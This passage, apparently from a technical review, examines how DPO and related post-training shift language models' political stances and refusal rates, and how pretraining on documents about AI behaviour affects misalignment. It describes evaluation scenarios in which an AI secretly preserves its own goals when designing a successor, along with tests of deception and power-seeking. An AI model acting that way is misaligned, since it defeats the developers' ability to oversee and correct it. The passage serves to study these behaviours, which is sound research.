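| Average of 11 topics | +0.42 | +0.49 | +0.44 | +0.23 |

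DPO can move a model far from its starting stances. On abortion, the share of the Llama model's answers that were opposed rose by 0.90, so it was at most 10% before training and at least 90% afterwards. At the listed batch size of 32, three passes over the synthetic data take about 890 updates, compared with 5,700 for UltraFeedback. DPO on the synthetic data therefore moved the stances several times as far as DPO on UltraFeedback, with less than a sixth of the updates.

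The experiment is less conclusive about which feature of the ordinary data kept the stances stable. The synthetic data differ from UltraFeedback in subject as well as in the gap between responses. All the synthetic pairs concern the tested topics, whereas UltraFeedback covers many subjects and has few prompts about immigration or abortion. Training on the same 9,453 prompts with their original responses would separate the two effects.

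### How much the starting stance still matters

Bhatia and colleagues argue that the checkpoint still limits DPO. They say DPO amplifies a stance the checkpoint already favours, but moves the model only part of the way towards one it doesn't favour. They base this mainly on immigration, where the Llama model moved slightly further towards support than towards opposition.

The other topics don't all fit this account. When the preferred answers in the data opposed climate action, the share of the Llama model's answers that supported it fell by 0.40 and the share that opposed it rose by 0.57. Opposition became the model's most common stance, although the checkpoint had supported climate action in at least 40% of its answers. Qwen3-4B fits the account better. On the same topic and data, its supportive share fell by 0.37, but most of that shifted to neutral answers. Both models had SFT on the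 same conversations, so the difference must come from the pretrained models or from how they responded to SFT.

The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. Bhatia and colleagues state that the gradient is strongest when the reference model already gives the chosen response a high probability, but in an ordinary run every pair starts with the same marginal gradient. They also report that stances moved less at smaller betas, whereas a smaller beta should have let them move further if the pull towards the reference were holding them in place.

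The initial weights could leave a model's stance only partly shifted after DPO, even without any pull from the reference model. Suppose a checkpoint supports a policy in 30% of its answers and opposes it in 3%. If training towards either stance raises that stance's log-odds by 3, training towards support would raise it to 90%, while training towards opposition would raise it to only 38% because it started lower. This is a simplification, since DPO acts on complete responses and not directly on stances.

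SimPO, which has no reference model, moved the Llama model further than DPO did on two of the three UltraFeedback topics, but much less on the synthetic data. When the synthetic data preferred supportive answers on immigration, for example, SimPO raised their share by 0.15 and DPO by 0.53. Removing the reference therefore doesn't consistently move a model further from its starting stances. The comparison is loose, because DPO's learning rate was 20 times as high as SimPO's.

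A better test of the starting checkpoint's effect would compare the WildChat and Alpaca versions of the same pretrained model after identical DPO. Bhatia and colleagues ran this experiment, but their paper lists identical drift magnitudes for the Alpaca versions of Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B. At least one set must be wrong, so neither is safe to use.

### Refusals that disappear at different rates

DPO on UltraFeedback changes refusals much more than stances. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found this in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, which tested whether checkpoints that behave alike after SFT also respond alike to DPO.

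The experiment used six copies of an early OLMo-2-1B checkpoint that had trained on about 49 billion tokens. Each copy trained on a further 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics or safety material. The safety material described harmful requests, gave unsafe draft answers and criticised those answers. All the copies then had the same SFT, which included examples of refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs.

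After SFT, the web and safety versions were within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, general capability and instruction following. The table shows how many percentage points each version's refusal rate on harmful requests then fell during DPO, averaged over three random seeds.

| Test set | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
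| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

DPO removed much of what SFT had taught both models about refusing, so the fact that stances stay stable on UltraFeedback doesn't imply that other behaviour does. Perhaps UltraFeedback's preference for helpful answers weakens refusals but not stances. Counting the pairs in which one response refuses and the other complies would help to test this.

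The 8-point difference between the two versions is direct evidence that a checkpoint's measured behaviour doesn't determine how DPO will change it. The safety version never refused more than the web version before DPO, but it kept more of its refusals afterwards. The other four kinds of text gave little or no protection. Safety text also had to come last to give this benefit, even when two versions had seen the same material in opposite orders.

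Lu and colleagues used each version's SFT checkpoint as its reference model, so the protection could have come through the initial weights or the reference model. They found a similar difference with a second model family and when they replaced DPO with reinforcement learning. The effect nearly vanished when the final text amounted to only a few hundredths of a per cent of earlier training. A short final stage of this kind may therefore make little difference in a fully trained model.

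### Dispositions learned in pretraining

Larger differences in pretraining can remain visible after both SFT and DPO. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, varying what the models read about AI. The baseline used ordinary web text, and another model used the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more had synthetic documents added, making up about 1% of the data. One model's documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described them behaving well. Further versions received these documents only in midtraining, the last 9% or so of the run.

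To measure alignment, Tice and colleagues wrote scenarios in which an AI system must choose between two actions. In one scenario, the system designs its successor and can either follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own goals. The misalignment rate is how often the model chooses the bad action, averaged over eight versions of each prompt.

All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO stages, modelled on Olmo 3's. The table shows misalignment rates on 2,671 scenarios. The prompts for the middle column describe the model as an AI assistant, and the prompts for the last column describe it as a "helpful, honest, and harmless" AI assistant.

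| Text about AI in pretraining | Before SFT | After SFT and DPO | After SFT and DPO, "harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Most of it removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Bad behaviour added in midtraining | 67.2% | 46.8% | 42.3% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Good behaviour added in midtraining | 6.0% | 20.2% | 13.8% |

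Before SFT, the model with good examples throughout pretraining was 35.5 points below the baseline. After DPO, it was still 28.6 points below with the plain assistant prompt and 24.2 points below with the other prompt, so about two thirds to four fifths of the difference remained. The synthetic documents covered the situations in these scenarios, but the difference was similar on 1,503 scenarios they did not cover.

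Bad examples had a less predictable effect. Before post-training, the model trained on them throughout pretraining had a higher misalignment rate than the baseline, but afterwards its rate was much lower than the baseline's. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. A model trained on the same kind of documents only in midtraining stayed worse than the baseline. So post-training didn't always preserve the ranking of checkpoints before SFT, although the benefit of good examples mostly persisted.

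The preference data may again explain part of this persistence. About a tenth of the DPO pairs concerned safety, and these dealt mostly with toxic content and dangerous requests from users. The scenarios test deception and power-seeking by the AI itself, so the pairs provided little training signal to change the models' choices in them. However, post-training removed most of the differences between the models on a separate personality test.

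Tice and colleagues didn't report misalignment rates after SFT but before DPO, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages. They also trained only one model of each kind, and a choice between two written options is a limited test of how a model would act.

Studies of other training methods disagree about how long such effects last. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the production versions of two Gemini 3 models with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. The two sets of models had very similar results on safety tests, even though the production versions had gone through later stages that included reinforcement learning. The researchers caution against assuming the same for other model families. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes one earlier study in which the effects of midtraining persisted through reinforcement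 learning, and another in which they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason at length.
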